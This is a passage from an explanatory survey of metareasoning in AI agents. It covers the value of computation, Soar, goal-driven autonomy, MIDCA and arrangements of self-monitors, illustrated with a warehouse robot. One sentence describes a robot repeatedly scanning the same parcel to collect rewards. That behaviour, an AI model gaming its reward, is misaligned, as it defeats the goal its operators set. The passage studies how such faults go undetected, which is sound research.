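The monitor also uses computing power. To account for this, Anderson and colleagues divide performance by the resources used, then multiply by the value of performance relative to resources. In their example, an ordinary system gets one unit of performance from one unit of resources, while a monitored one gets two from ten. The ordinary system therefore has five times the performance per unit of resources. They say that if a unit of performance is worth ten times as much as a unit of resources, the monitored system scores twice as high as the ordinary one.

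This must be a mistake, because Q multiplies both sides and the ratio stays at 5 to 1. It works better to subtract the cost. At $1 per unit of performance and 10 cents per unit of resources, the ordinary system earns 90 cents and the monitored one $1, so monitoring wins narrowly. If C is the cost of running the monitor, in units of performance, the condition becomes

D × V − F × I > C

The monitor that gained 40 is then worth running only if C is below 40.

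### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same kind of subtraction to single steps of thinking. In their theory, which Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, review, an agent always has a default action, the best one it has found so far. A computation S is useful if it leads the agent to a better one. Its net value is

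V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

where Δ(S) is the expected improvement in the agent's choice and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that the computation takes. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, and then it acts. The rule for reconsidering a plan, p × g > c, is a simple case of this.

Suppose the robot's usual route takes 10 minutes, and it needs half a minute to work out how long another route would take. If the other route is equally likely to take 6 or 16 minutes, the robot saves 4 minutes half the time, or 2 minutes on average, so the computation is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 minutes. If the other route might take anything from 12 to 30 minutes, the computation is worth −0.5 minutes, because no answer would change the robot's choice, even though it is very uncertain about the route. Likewise, checking the battery gauge is only worthwhile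 if some possible result would make the robot act differently.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this approach in a program that plays Othello. It beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that examines moves to a fixed depth and skips those that can't affect the result. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* describes a refined version that won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

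Russell and Wefald's program valued each computation as if it were the last before acting, although they showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that such an agent tends to stop thinking too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

For example, suppose a robot's usual route takes 10 minutes, and a shortcut takes 4 minutes if two doors are both open and 20 otherwise. Each door is open half the time, and the robot can check one by radio in half a minute. Checking only one door saves no time, because even if that door is open, the shortcut takes 12 minutes on average and the robot would still take its usual route. But if the robot also checks the second door whenever the first is open, it finds both open one time in four and saves 6 minutes. This saves 1.5 minutes on average,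 while the checks take 0.75.

The same problem arises with a monitor that waits for three surprises. Recording the first surprise changes nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would see no value in recording it.

Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the state of both doors in advance would save the robot 1.5 minutes on average, and each check takes 0.5 minutes, so it should make no more than three checks on average. The number can be higher in a single case because evidence sometimes cancels out.

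Working out these values takes time too, and finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable. Most agents therefore need an approximation or a fixed rule, such as checking the charge after every trip.

### Faults that no expectation catches

An agent that monitors only its own performance misses opportunities. If the penalty in one corner of the grid becomes a large reward, a learner that avoids the corner earns as much as before, so nothing violates its expectations. Anderson and colleagues argue that an agent can ignore changes that don't affect its performance, but they acknowledge this exception. They suggest that directed exploration, which would force the learner to visit neglected squares, might help after the monitor has detected an anomaly. Here the monitor detects no anomaly, so nothing triggers the exploration.

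An agent can also miss a gradual decline if it learns its expectations from recent experience. Suppose the robot's motors lose 1 percent of their speed each week, and it compares each week's deliveries with the week before. It will never see a drop of 15 percent, even after the motors have lost half their speed. A comparison with its performance when new would reveal the decline, but that comparison becomes misleading if the warehouse changes for good reasons.

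An agent can't detect that a gauge reads ten points too high by comparing its predictions with its observations, because the fault affects both equally. Contradictions among beliefs can also go undetected. Active logic detects a direct conflict between two statements, but no general procedure can find every conflict that emerges only after further inference.

Other faults violate an expectation only after the damage is done. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues added the loop to a program that plays Bolo, a tank video game. One of the program's expectations was that its tank would survive. When a hostile gun post destroyed the tank, the program detected the anomaly and learned to fire on such posts before trying to capture them. It could learn this only because the game gives players a new tank after each loss.

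If the goal itself is wrong, everything may go as the agent expects. The robot that earns rewards for scanning the same parcel over and over expects a reward for each scan and gets one. To detect this fault, it would need an expectation about something other than its reward, such as how many parcels leave on the lorries.

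## How does a detected fault lead to a correction?

An agent that has noticed a fault still has to decide what to change. Suppose the warehouse robot orders its wheels to carry it ten metres down aisle 3, but the next shelf marker shows that it has moved only nine. A wheel has slipped on a wet floor. The robot could change any of five things:

| What changes | Correction after the slip | How long it lasts |
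|---|---|---|
| The action | Drive the missing metre | Until the robot reaches the marker |
| The plan | Take aisle 5 instead | Until the delivery is over |
| The goal | Get the floor dried | Until the floor is dry |
| Stored knowledge | Expect to slip on wet floors | Until something revises it |
| The reasoning method | Use a planner that allows for uncertain distances | Until something switches it back |

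Corrections lower in the table usually affect more of what the robot does later, so they do more good if the diagnosis is right and more harm if it is wrong. If the robot attributes the fault to a wet floor when the cause is a worn tyre, driving the missing metre still works, because a feedback loop needs no diagnosis. But a request to dry the floor wastes a cleaner's time, and a new belief about wet floors could mislead the robot for months.

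### Soar: a missing decision opens a subproblem

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s, makes decisions. The agent chooses among operators, which can be external actions such as driving forward or internal ones such as adding two numbers. Separate rules propose, compare and apply operators. The comparison rules produce preferences, for example that one operator is better than another. In each cycle, Soar takes in sensor data and lets all matching rules fire until nothing more changes. It then selects an operator, applies it and sends commands to the motors.

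If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar registers what Fan and Lan call a typed impasse. The Soar manual defines four types, the last of which has two forms:

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | Example after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Nothing ranks the candidates | The robot could slow down or take aisle 5 |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other | One rule ranks slowing down higher, another ranks aisle 5 higher |
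| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators, or both require and prohibit one | One rule requires a stop and another prohibits it |
| State no-change | No acceptable operator is available | The robot has no response to a slip |
| Operator no-change | The selected operator isn't carried through | No rule turns "slow down" into a motor command |

When Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a substate, a separate workspace for solving the subproblem. The substate contains a description of why the impasse arose, which *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) calls an entry for metacognitive reasoning.

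When the two options tie, the robot can use the substate to simulate both. It estimates that driving slowly down aisle 3 will take three minutes and that using aisle 5 will take four. It then adds to the original state a preference for slowing down. This breaks the tie, so Soar selects the slow-down operator and deletes the substate. If the robot couldn't choose how to estimate the times, a second impasse would create another substate beneath the first.

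The original state stays active while the robot works in a substate. If a forklift blocks aisle 5 while the robot is still comparing routes, the proposal to go that way disappears, leaving only one candidate, so the substate closes. The robot can also track how long it has spent in a substate and settle for a poor or even random choice when it has to hurry.

An impasse means only that the agent has no decision about what to do next. If a robot slips but has a rule for driving on, it will drive on without reaching an impasse. To notice that it is a metre short, it needs another rule that compares the distance it ordered with the position given by the shelf marker.

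An operator no-change impasse is also ambiguous. Laird points out that it arises whenever an action takes several cycles to complete, and that the agent should then usually wait. A robot whose wheels are spinning in a puddle could therefore keep waiting even though it will never arrive.

### Turning the solution into a rule

When a substate produces a result, Soar can store the solution as a new rule, called a chunk. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts they used from the original state. These facts become the chunk's conditions, and the result becomes its action. In the example, the conditions might be that the floor is wet and that driving slowly takes less time than the detour. Soar also replaces specific objects with variables where it can, so the chunk may apply to other aisles. The next time the conditions hold, the chunk fires immediately,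 so no tie arises.

A more general chunk saves more work. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, one arithmetic program learned 1,263 rules, many of them tied to particular digits, under an older version of chunking and only eight under a newer version.

The chapter calls a chunk correct if it produces exactly the results the original reasoning would have produced, so a correct chunk can preserve a mistake. If the robot wrongly assumed in the substate that slowing down would stop the slipping, the chunk stores that conclusion and prevents the impasse in which the robot might have reconsidered it. Soar can adjust numeric preferences through reinforcement learning, but they only matter when the other preferences leave the choice open. Poor results would therefore not weaken a chunk that simply ranks slowing down as better.

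Chunks can also apply too widely. Suppose that while in the substate, the robot recalls from long-term memory that cleaners mop aisle 3 on Mondays. Soar treats the recalled fact as local to the substate, so it doesn't become a condition of the chunk. The robot might then slow down in every aisle, every day.

The manual describes several such problems, and Soar has filters against some of them. For example, it doesn't learn a chunk from a substate in which it chose an operator at random, because the same reasoning could have ended differently. Some known problems have no filter yet. Other filters are off by default, as is chunking itself.

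### Goal-driven autonomy: an explanation yields a goal

Soar's impasse does not specify what the agent should do about the world. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) proposed a more specific sequence for unexpected events, in which the agent explains what happened and uses the explanation to form a new goal.

A fault leads to a correction in four steps. A discrepancy detector compares the expected ten metres with the observed nine. An explanation generator gives a wet floor as a possible cause. A goal formulator turns this explanation into the goal of getting the floor dried. A goal manager then rates the urgency of the new goal, so the robot may still deliver its parcel first if the lorry is about to leave.

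Dannenhauer's *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* gives the example of a naval convoy that meets an unknown vessel while delivering equipment. An agent that only replans would look for another way to complete the delivery. A goal-driven agent can instead decide to return to port, or to hold the convoy while its escorts identify the vessel.

Molineaux and colleagues built ARTUE, an agent that controlled a ship in a navy training simulation. In one scenario, it was identifying nearby ships when a hidden submarine attacked, and it added the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. The designers had written the principles that linked explanations to goals and had given each goal a fixed intensity. ARTUE performed worse without its goal-reasoning component, and Molineaux and colleagues concluded that every component was necessary.

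McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, call this weak evidence. An engine designed around a carburettor won't run without one, but a fuel-injected engine doesn't need one. They argue that a good planner can switch between goals without a separate component for goal reasoning.

They tested this with a navy ship that had to protect four cargo ships on a 7 by 7 grid. Between one and three submarines were hidden in the grid, and the ship could only detect those within one square of it. The agent had no list of goals, only costs:

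| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The navy ship moves | 1 |
| The navy ship takes damage | 10 |
| The navy ship is lost | 40 |
| A cargo ship takes damage | 20 |
| A cargo ship is lost | 80 |

The agent chose each move by a method called hindsight optimization. It first sampled 30 possible worlds that fitted what it had seen. In each world, it found the lowest-cost plan over the next few steps for every possible first move. It then made the move with the lowest average cost across the worlds.

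McKenney and Ruml ran the agent for 30 steps in each of 200 random worlds, three times per world. On average, it performed better than ships that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed rectangle, or patrolled but went to help any cargo ship attacked nearby. Only a planner that could see all the submarines did better. The agent also began to patrol without being programmed to. Even a version that never updated its beliefs about the submarines did much better than the patrols, so looking ahead accounted for much of the advantage.

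McKenney and Ruml's experiment shows that a planner can produce goal-like behaviour from costs alone. However, they didn't run ARTUE or any other goal-driven agent in these worlds, so the experiment can't show which design works better. Someone also had to choose the costs, much as ARTUE's designers had to choose its goals.

### One discrepancy, several causes

The metre may be missing because the floor is wet, the tyre is worn, or someone put the shelf marker in the wrong place. If a goal-driven robot settles on the wrong explanation, it will pursue the wrong goal as competently as it would the right one. For example, it could have aisle 3 dried repeatedly while its tyre keeps wearing down.

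A planner that samples possible worlds can choose a correction by weighing several explanations of a fault. Suppose the robot assigns a 70 percent probability to a wet floor and a 30 percent probability to a worn tyre. Driving on slowly delays it by 2 minutes if the floor is wet and 20 if the tyre is worn, because it may get stuck. Going to the workshop delays it by 6 minutes in either case. The average delay from driving on is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 minutes, so the robot should go to the workshop, even though the wet floor is the more likely cause and driving on would be better if the planner considered only that cause.

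Hindsight optimization has a different weakness. Within each sampled world, the planner treats the cause of the slip as known, so it would rate half a minute spent inspecting the tyre no higher than half a minute spent waiting. A robot that uses this method needs some other reason to run a test, such as a rule to try a second aisle. If it slips there too, the tyre is more likely to be the cause.

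### MIDCA: two cycles with matching phases

MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, includes goal-driven autonomy and adds a second cycle that corrects the agent's reasoning. The paper *MIDCA* (2016) presents it as an architecture "for self-regulated autonomy". The two cycles have matching phases:

| Phase | Cognitive cycle | Metacognitive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive or Monitor | Observe the world | Read a record of recent reasoning |
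| Interpret | Detect and explain a discrepancy, form a goal | Do the same for a failure of reasoning |
| Evaluate | Drop goals the agent has achieved | Drop achieved goals about reasoning |
| Intend | Commit to a goal | Commit to a goal about reasoning |
| Plan | Find actions that achieve it | Find changes to reasoning that achieve it |
| Act or Control | Change the world | Change the cognitive cycle |

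The record, called a trace, contains the inputs and outputs of each phase. The metacognitive cycle checks it against expectations such as "if there is a goal before planning, there is a plan afterwards". The cognitive cycle handles the slipping wheel as long as the robot can explain the missing metre. If the Interpret phase finds no explanation, this violates an expectation, and the metacognitive cycle starts working on that failure.

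Some versions of the software do not fully implement the phases in the table. In *MIDCA, Version 1.4 User Manual and Tutorial*, Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues list only three changes that the metacognitive cycle could make: adding a module, removing a module and transforming a goal. They describe the cycle's methods for explaining failures and forming goals as simple and hand-engineered. Its Evaluate phase did not yet do anything.

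### Two routes to a new goal

The 2016 paper compared two ways for the cognitive cycle to form goals. In a simulation, the agent stacked blocks and pyramids to build towers and houses, but the blocks sometimes caught fire. It earned a point for each piece that wasn't burning in a finished building.

One version of the agent pursued only the goals that a user gave it and ignored the fires. A second, statistical version used a decision tree to determine when to put out a fire. It had learned the tree from examples of situations in which it should or should not form a goal. The third version was knowledge-based. When a block it expected to be clear was on fire, it retrieved an explanation that an arsonist might be responsible, then formed the goal of finding and arresting the arsonist.

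As fires became more likely, the statistical version's score fell towards that of the agent that ignored them. The knowledge-based version stayed close to a perfect score because arresting the arsonist prevented further fires. Removing a cause can be more effective than treating each symptom, but the designers had supplied an explanation that suited their simulation. If lightning had caused the fires, searching for an arsonist would have wasted time while the blocks burned.

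The robot faces a similar choice when it keeps finding puddles. It would call a cleaner each time under the statistical route, and look for a leaking pipe under the knowledge-based route. If calling a cleaner takes 5 minutes and finding the leak takes 60, the search saves time after the 12th puddle, provided there is a leak.

The paper also demonstrated the metacognitive cycle, which detected when the planner failed to produce a plan and replaced it with another planner. This version set the goal of fixing the planner without first explaining why there was no plan. That works if the planner is at fault, but if pallets block every aisle, no planner can find a route, and the robot should change its goal instead.

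### Learning from a failure to explain

*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) presents the first complete version of the metacognitive cycle and distinguishes three kinds of goal for it: to change the reasoning method, to change the agent's goals, or to learn something. Cox and colleagues tested the learning goal on a simulated gardener that had to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones.

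The gardener's model of spraying left out the fact that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. After it sprayed an invasive plant, a native plant next to it died. The cognitive cycle detected the loss but couldn't explain it. The metacognitive cycle then retrieved a stored explanation for failures of this kind, which was incomplete knowledge of the spray action. From this it formed the goal of learning how spraying works and made a one-step plan to run a learning program.

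The program compared examples from failed plans and found a rule, for instance that spraying a square also affects the square to its north. MIDCA added this effect to its description of the spray action, and its planner accounted for it from then on. Similarly, the robot could learn that an order to drive ten metres moves it only nine on a wet floor. It would need a water sensor to learn this, because without one it might attribute the slips to the aisle or the day of the week.

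The stored explanation applied only if no other agent was nearby. If the gardener had seen someone else spraying, it could have blamed that person and left its own knowledge unchanged. But if someone had been spraying out of sight, the gardener might have changed knowledge that was already accurate.

Cox and colleagues compared the learning agent with one that simply carried out plans to remove every invasive plant. They ran two experiments of 2,000 random trials each, with 100 trials for each number of goals from 1 to 20. Native plants made up 75 percent of the plants in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second. The learning agent achieved more of its goals than the other agent in both experiments, but by a smaller margin in the second.

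The lead may have shrunk because the learning agent had to spare more invasive plants to save about as many native ones. Cox and colleagues instead attribute the smaller lead to fewer native plants standing next to invasive ones, which seems wrong. If each plant corresponds to one goal, a problem with 20 goals has 15 native and 5 invasive plants in the first mix, which makes 75 possible native-invasive pairs. The second mix has 12 and 8, which makes 96, so random placement should put more of them next to each other.

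The comparison also provides little evidence about metacognition itself. The other agent neither learned nor rejected harmful goals, so an ordinary learning program might have closed much of the gap without a second, metacognitive cycle. Cox and colleagues consider a comparison with non-metacognitive learning problematic because they regard deliberate learning as itself metacognitive. They acknowledge that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to act than to reason about its reasoning. In their version, a full metacognitive cycle ran after every phase of the cognitive cycle.

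### When the correction is worse than the fault

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a day and slips on the ten that cross the wet patch, losing half a minute each time. The fault then delays it by 5 minutes a day. If the robot learns an overly general rule that adds a minute to every trip, the correction delays it by 100 minutes a day.

The robot may not notice when the floor has dried and its rule to drive slowly is no longer useful. It expects slow trips and gets them, so no anomaly occurs. It also doesn't slip, which makes the rule look successful. To find out that the rule is no longer useful, the robot would have to drive at normal speed now and then. One safeguard is to give the correction a release condition, as with a commitment. For example, the robot could drop the rule after a week unless a test at normal speed leads to another slip.

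*Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) proposes that MIDCA's metacognitive cycle should look for weak points in a plan and change the plan before a fault occurs. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a grid where wind may blow it into a sandpit at any of four points. Getting out takes three actions, or one with a grappling hook, but buying and packing the hook takes two.

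The hook saves two actions each time the agent lands in a sandpit, so it is worth taking only if the agent lands in a sandpit at least once on average. If the chance is the same at each of the four points, it must be at least 25 percent. When calmer weather lowers the chance below that, taking the hook uses more actions on average than it saves.

An agent that is unsure of its diagnosis can often try a small correction first. Let a be the cost of the small correction, p the probability that it works and b the cost of the larger one. Trying the small one first costs a + (1 − p) × b on average, so it is cheaper than going straight to the larger one when

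a < p × b

If driving slowly for a test trip takes 2 minutes and solves the problem seven times in ten, while a repair takes an hour, the robot should try the test trip first, because it saves an average of 42 minutes of repair time. This assumes that the robot can tell whether the correction worked and that a failed attempt does no further harm. A worn tyre could violate the first assumption by gripping well enough at low speed to pass the test, and the second by bursting on the way.

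## Should the monitor be a separate part of the agent?

An agent can correct a fault only if something detects it, and the detector can fail too. Suppose the warehouse robot's route planner should stop searching after ten seconds. A programmer can put the time check inside the planner, so that it checks the clock after examining each route. If a bug traps the planner halfway through a route, it never reaches the check and the robot stands still. A separate program with its own timer would detect this. But that program may also have bugs, in which case the robot needs another monitor to detect them.

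### Four arrangements

Nolte and colleagues sorted existing architectures by how they arrange the monitoring. They searched 16 databases, which returned 5,689 records, and ended up with 101 relevant reports. They included only architectures that keep a record of their own processing over time, so an agent that checks itself and immediately discards the result doesn't count. The review gives the number of architectures as 36 in the abstract, 37 in the body and 35 in the discussion. Its figure of 54.1 percent for the most common arrangement fits a total of 37.

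| Arrangement | What monitors what | Systems in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | A meta-level monitors the object level | 54.1 percent |
| One level | A single level monitors itself | Nearly a fifth |
| Tower | Each level monitors the one below | One |
| Mutual monitoring | Several equal meta-levels monitor the object level and one another | One, plus two with similar ideas |

Few designers said which arrangement they used, so one of the reviewers classified the systems. Some reports gave too little information for this.

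CARINA has an object level and a meta-level, which runs one cycle to monitor reasoning and another to monitor memory. *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, by Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues, tests this design with an agent that matches Spanish descriptions of a community's problems to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The agent processed answers from 15 students, one of whom had written "ratero", meaning thief. The object level couldn't match this word to a goal. The meta-level traced the failure to memory, where none of the agent's roughly 300 concepts connected the word to a goal, and recommended a deeper search. A synonym then led to the goal on peace and justice. Caro and colleagues conclude that two cycles work better than one, but they didn't test a version with one. A rule in the object level to try synonyms would also have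 solved this case.

The BICA family of architectures has one level. Its memory contains mental states with labels such as "I-Now", "I-Past" and "She-Past", and the same mechanism processes all of them. When the agent thinks about its own thinking, a state called "I-Meta" briefly replaces "I-Now". A robot built this way could use the program that reasons about aisles to reason about its own search for a route, if it had a description of that search.

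*A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (SALS; Morgan, 2013) describes an architecture with five layers. From the bottom up, these are built-in reactions, learned reactions, a deliberative layer that plans physical actions, a reflective layer that plans how to deliberate, and a super-reflective layer that plans how to reflect. Knowledge refers only downwards. The deliberative layer can represent the physical world, and the reflective layer can represent the deliberative layer's plans, but the deliberative layer cannot represent the reflective layer's plans.

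Morgan describes a robot arm that has to put one block on another. The reflective layer decides to try recently learned plans first, so the deliberative layer picks "stack a cube on a pyramid", and the cube falls off. The deliberative layer learns that a block dropped on a pyramid ends up on the table. The reflective layer learns that trying recent plans first leads to failure with this kind of goal. Next time it starts with the oldest plan, which is to stack a pyramid on a cube, and this works. Morgan points out that the deliberative layer would eventually have found the same plan by working through its list. The reflective layer's lesson is also unreliable, since the oldest plan was a good one only by chance.

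In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, Kennedy and Sloman had several meta-levels monitor and repair one another. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) describes how this worked in a simulation where a vehicle collected treasure, avoided ditches and recharged. The experimenters injected faults, such as a failure to see a nearby ditch. Each meta-level had a model of which rules normally fire during each activity. If the pattern changed and the vehicle's situation unexpectedly got worse, the meta-level replaced the suspect rules with a trusted backup.

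The meta-levels learned these models in stages. First, both watched the object level work normally in a protected environment. Then they took turns repairing faults in the object level, so each could learn what the other's repairs looked like. After that, each could detect when the other was behaving abnormally. The method assumes that a meta-level behaves much the same when repairing another meta-level as when repairing the object level. It also assumes that nothing is wrong during training, because the meta-levels would learn any existing fault as normal.

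### A monitor that keeps running

The best reason for a separate monitor is that it can keep running when the rest of the agent has stopped. *Artificial Consciousness and Security* (2019) notes that a program can only monitor itself if it hasn't crashed. It adds that a program cannot in general tell whether it is in an endless loop, because no program can decide for every program whether it will ever finish (the halting problem).

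But the halting problem limits a separate monitor just as much. The monitor gets around this by using a deadline. If it stops every search after ten seconds, it will catch every endless loop, but it will sometimes stop a search that would have finished after eleven. A deadline inside the planner would work too if the planner could be relied on to check it. A separate monitor runs its own clock, so it can enforce the deadline even when the planner is stuck.

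For this reason, Kennedy insists that the levels run concurrently. If they take turns, a fault in the object level can prevent the monitor from ever running. MIDCA, the two-cycle architecture from the previous section, separates the two levels but runs their cycles in turn, so a planner that never finished would also keep the metacognitive cycle from running.

The monitor should also fail for different reasons from the thing it monitors. Suppose a planner and its monitor each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If they share a memory chip that corrupts both of them on one day in 1,000, they fail together on about 11 days in 10,000. A second monitor on the same chip would hardly help, because the chip causes about 10 of those 11 joint failures.

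Sharing knowledge can also be harmful. Kennedy notes that if two meta-levels use the same knowledge and methods, neither has grounds for questioning the other's conclusions. To avoid this, one meta-level could examine which rules fired while the other examines how the contents of short-term memory changed.

*Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) gives a reason for separation that applies even when nothing is broken. Suppose the robot has five driving methods, for wet floors, crowded aisles and so on. Without a separate selector, each method needs code to decide when to stop and which of the other four should take over, so there could be 20 switching rules. A selector that monitors the conditions needs only five, one for each method. A programmer can also improve one method without rewriting the others.

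### Who monitors the monitor?

The usual objection to a separate monitor is that it leads to an infinite regress. If the agent needs a second module to monitor its thinking, it seems to need a third to monitor the second, and so on. Most two-level designs stop after the first monitor.

Leaving a monitor unmonitored is often reasonable, because the regress only follows if every monitor needs its own monitor. A ten-line timer has far fewer ways to fail than a route planner. Each extra monitor also helps less than the one before. Suppose undetected planner failures waste an average of 10 minutes a day, and each new monitor catches nine in ten of the failures that the earlier ones missed. The first monitor saves 9 minutes a day, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If each one takes half a minute a day to run, the robot should have two.

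Morgan argues that computing time in SALS grows only linearly with the number of reflective layers, so each new layer takes about as much time as the last. A system could therefore run many layers, though the top ones may not be worth the extra time. Sloman likewise allows any number of layers in principle but expects limits in practice.

An agent with one level avoids an endless series of modules because it can use the same mechanism to think about blocks, about its own thinking and about its monitoring. However, if that mechanism breaks, the agent loses all of these abilities at once and has nothing else to detect the fault.

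Mutual monitoring closes the series of monitors into a loop. According to Sloman, an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at the same time to avoid detection. *Artificial Consciousness and Security* rules out mutual monitoring, arguing that two processes that monitor each other are equivalent to one that monitors itself. This seems too strict, because Kennedy and Sloman's meta-levels only compare recent activity with a learned pattern and don't need to prove anything about what a program will do in future.

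A different problem with the loop is that its monitors can disagree. Suppose one monitor reports that the robot's planner has failed, while the other reports that the planner is fine and the first monitor is faulty. If both act, one may undo the other's repairs. Kennedy suggests that the first monitor to reach a decision should block the others until its action has had time to work. This prevents interference but favours the fastest monitor over the most accurate one, and a monitor that contains hostile code could do a lot of damage before the others intervene.

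For hostile environments, Kennedy therefore suggests a majority vote among at least three monitors. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. A third monitor can also watch while one of the others repairs the faulty one. Kennedy had already made three monitors work in a simple simulation, but training was more complicated because they also had to learn what normal voting looks like.

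Voting doesn't help if the backup contains the same mistake as the working copy. Kennedy and Sloman's system restores damaged rules without working out why they failed, so it can undo sabotage but not correct a bad design.

### One mechanism for thinking and thinking about thinking

The Common Model of Cognition is an abstract design that summarises what several cognitive architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, have in common. Working memory contains the agent's current situation and goals. Procedural memory stores knowledge of how to do things, and on each cycle it selects one action that changes working memory. Other modules handle perception, movement and stored facts.

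*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cycle can also handle metacognition. In the proposal, no structural boundary separates reasoning from reasoning about reasoning. The agent reasons about its own reasoning whenever it uses information in working memory about its own processing.

Most of the proposal describes how that information gets there. Each module has a process-state buffer, an area of working memory that shows, for instance, whether a memory search succeeded or how confident the agent is in the result. The agent can also use its episodic memory to reconstruct how it reasoned earlier. And it can represent past or imagined situations in working memory, marked so that it doesn't confuse them with the present.

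Laird and colleagues illustrate the buffers with Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word. An agent retrieves "tripe", and the buffer indicates that the word is uncommon. The agent then searches its episodic memory for an earlier game with this answer. It finds none, but the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar. An uncommon word is very unlikely to be familiar for any other reason, so the agent concludes that "tripe" was probably a previous answer and discards it.

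Another of their examples shows what episodic memory adds. A one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the whole job from episodic memory and notices that it keeps returning to the same state by closing the door and immediately reopening it. It imagines having just stored an item while others remain, and learns to leave the door open in that situation.

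With this design, the agent can use all its ordinary reasoning abilities to reason about itself, including the ability to learn from the result. Two-level systems often duplicate these abilities. MIDCA's two cycles have the same phases, and Meta-AQUA, the story-explaining program, uses the same algorithm to explain stories and its own failures. Nolte and colleagues take such similarities to suggest that many researchers consider cognition and metacognition closely related.

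The single cycle also has disadvantages. Procedural memory selects one action at a time, so the robot has to take time away from its route to think about its planner. The agent can inspect the contents of its long-term memory only after retrieving them into working memory. Laird and colleagues accept this limit because it keeps processing efficient. If the cycle stops, no other part of the agent can respond.

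Some of the monitoring is separate even in this design. The modules produce the signals in the buffers, and procedural memory responds to them. A failed memory search therefore produces a signal whether or not the agent was thinking about its memory. The proposal is a framework with worked examples, and Laird and colleagues report no experiments that compare it with a two-level design.

### Mechanisms and labels

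Part of the dispute is only about terminology, and the competing definitions don't help predict whether a robot will notice that its planner has frozen. BICA's designers argue that a system with separate modules for cognition and metacognition lacks true metacognition, because its cognition isn't applied to itself. Nelson and Narens required the meta-level to contain a model of the object level, and the object level to contain no model of the meta-level. Kennedy and Sloman's meta-levels fail this test because they model each other, although each can monitor and repair the other. Kennedy avoids the problem by treating "meta-level" and "object level" as roles that one component can play at the same time.

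The number of systems that count as having a separate monitor also depends on how their parts are labeled. When Soar can't decide what to do, it opens a separate workspace to solve the problem. Someone could easily call this a second level, but Laird and colleagues cite it as an example of their unified approach.

Designs can be compared by whether the monitor can run when the object level has stopped, whether it has its own sources of information, and whether a fault in the object level can change its code or data. Two designs that match on all three should behave similarly under the same faults, even if their diagrams show different numbers of components.

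Existing tests can't show which arrangement works best. In the reports they reviewed, Nolte and colleagues found no evaluation data for at least half of the systems. Only six systems, about 17 percent, had a quantitative test comparing the same agent with and without using records of its own thinking. Five of the six consistently did better with the records. For example, a tutoring program based on CARINA recommended resources that were available 98 percent of the time with the records and 71 percent without. In ACT-R, using the records generally made performance worse, except on randomised or smaller versions of the problem.

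The five successes include BICA, which has one level, and MIDCA, which has two, so both arrangements can be useful. However, no study compared one system with another, and nearly all the tests used simple games, puzzles or simulations.

A direct comparison could use one simulated warehouse robot with the same sensors, checks and total computing power in every version. Only the arrangement of the checks would change. The experimenters would inject the same faults into each version and record how many it noticed, how long it took, how many needless repairs it made and how many parcels it delivered. If the levels run concurrently, the arguments above predict these results:

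| Fault | One level | Two levels | Tower of three | Three mutual monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner picks a blocked aisle | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Main program freezes | Missed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| One monitor stops working | Depends on the other checks | Missed | Noticed unless it is the top one | Noticed |
| Shared battery gauge reads too high | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

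The experiment should also include long runs without faults, in which the one-level robot might deliver the most parcels because it uses no computing power for coordination. If freezes are rare enough, it could also deliver the most overall. Adding a two-level version whose levels take turns would show how much of the benefit comes from running them concurrently.

Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often can't test a system by switching off its metacognition, because the rest may not work without it. One program in their review simulates how young children discover better ways to add, and it would probably stop learning without its record of past attempts. Comparing arrangements avoids this problem because every version of the robot keeps its checks.

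## What do emotion-like signals add to an agent's control?

A monitor that detects danger helps only if it can make the rest of the agent respond in time. In people, emotion seems to help trigger such responses. Fear makes a pedestrian jump back from a car, and frustration makes someone stop pushing at a jammed door. Designers have borrowed three control functions from emotion: interrupting what the agent is doing, signalling whether it is making progress fast enough, and changing how it thinks. A signal can serve any of these functions whether or not the agent feels anything.

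### Simon's interrupt

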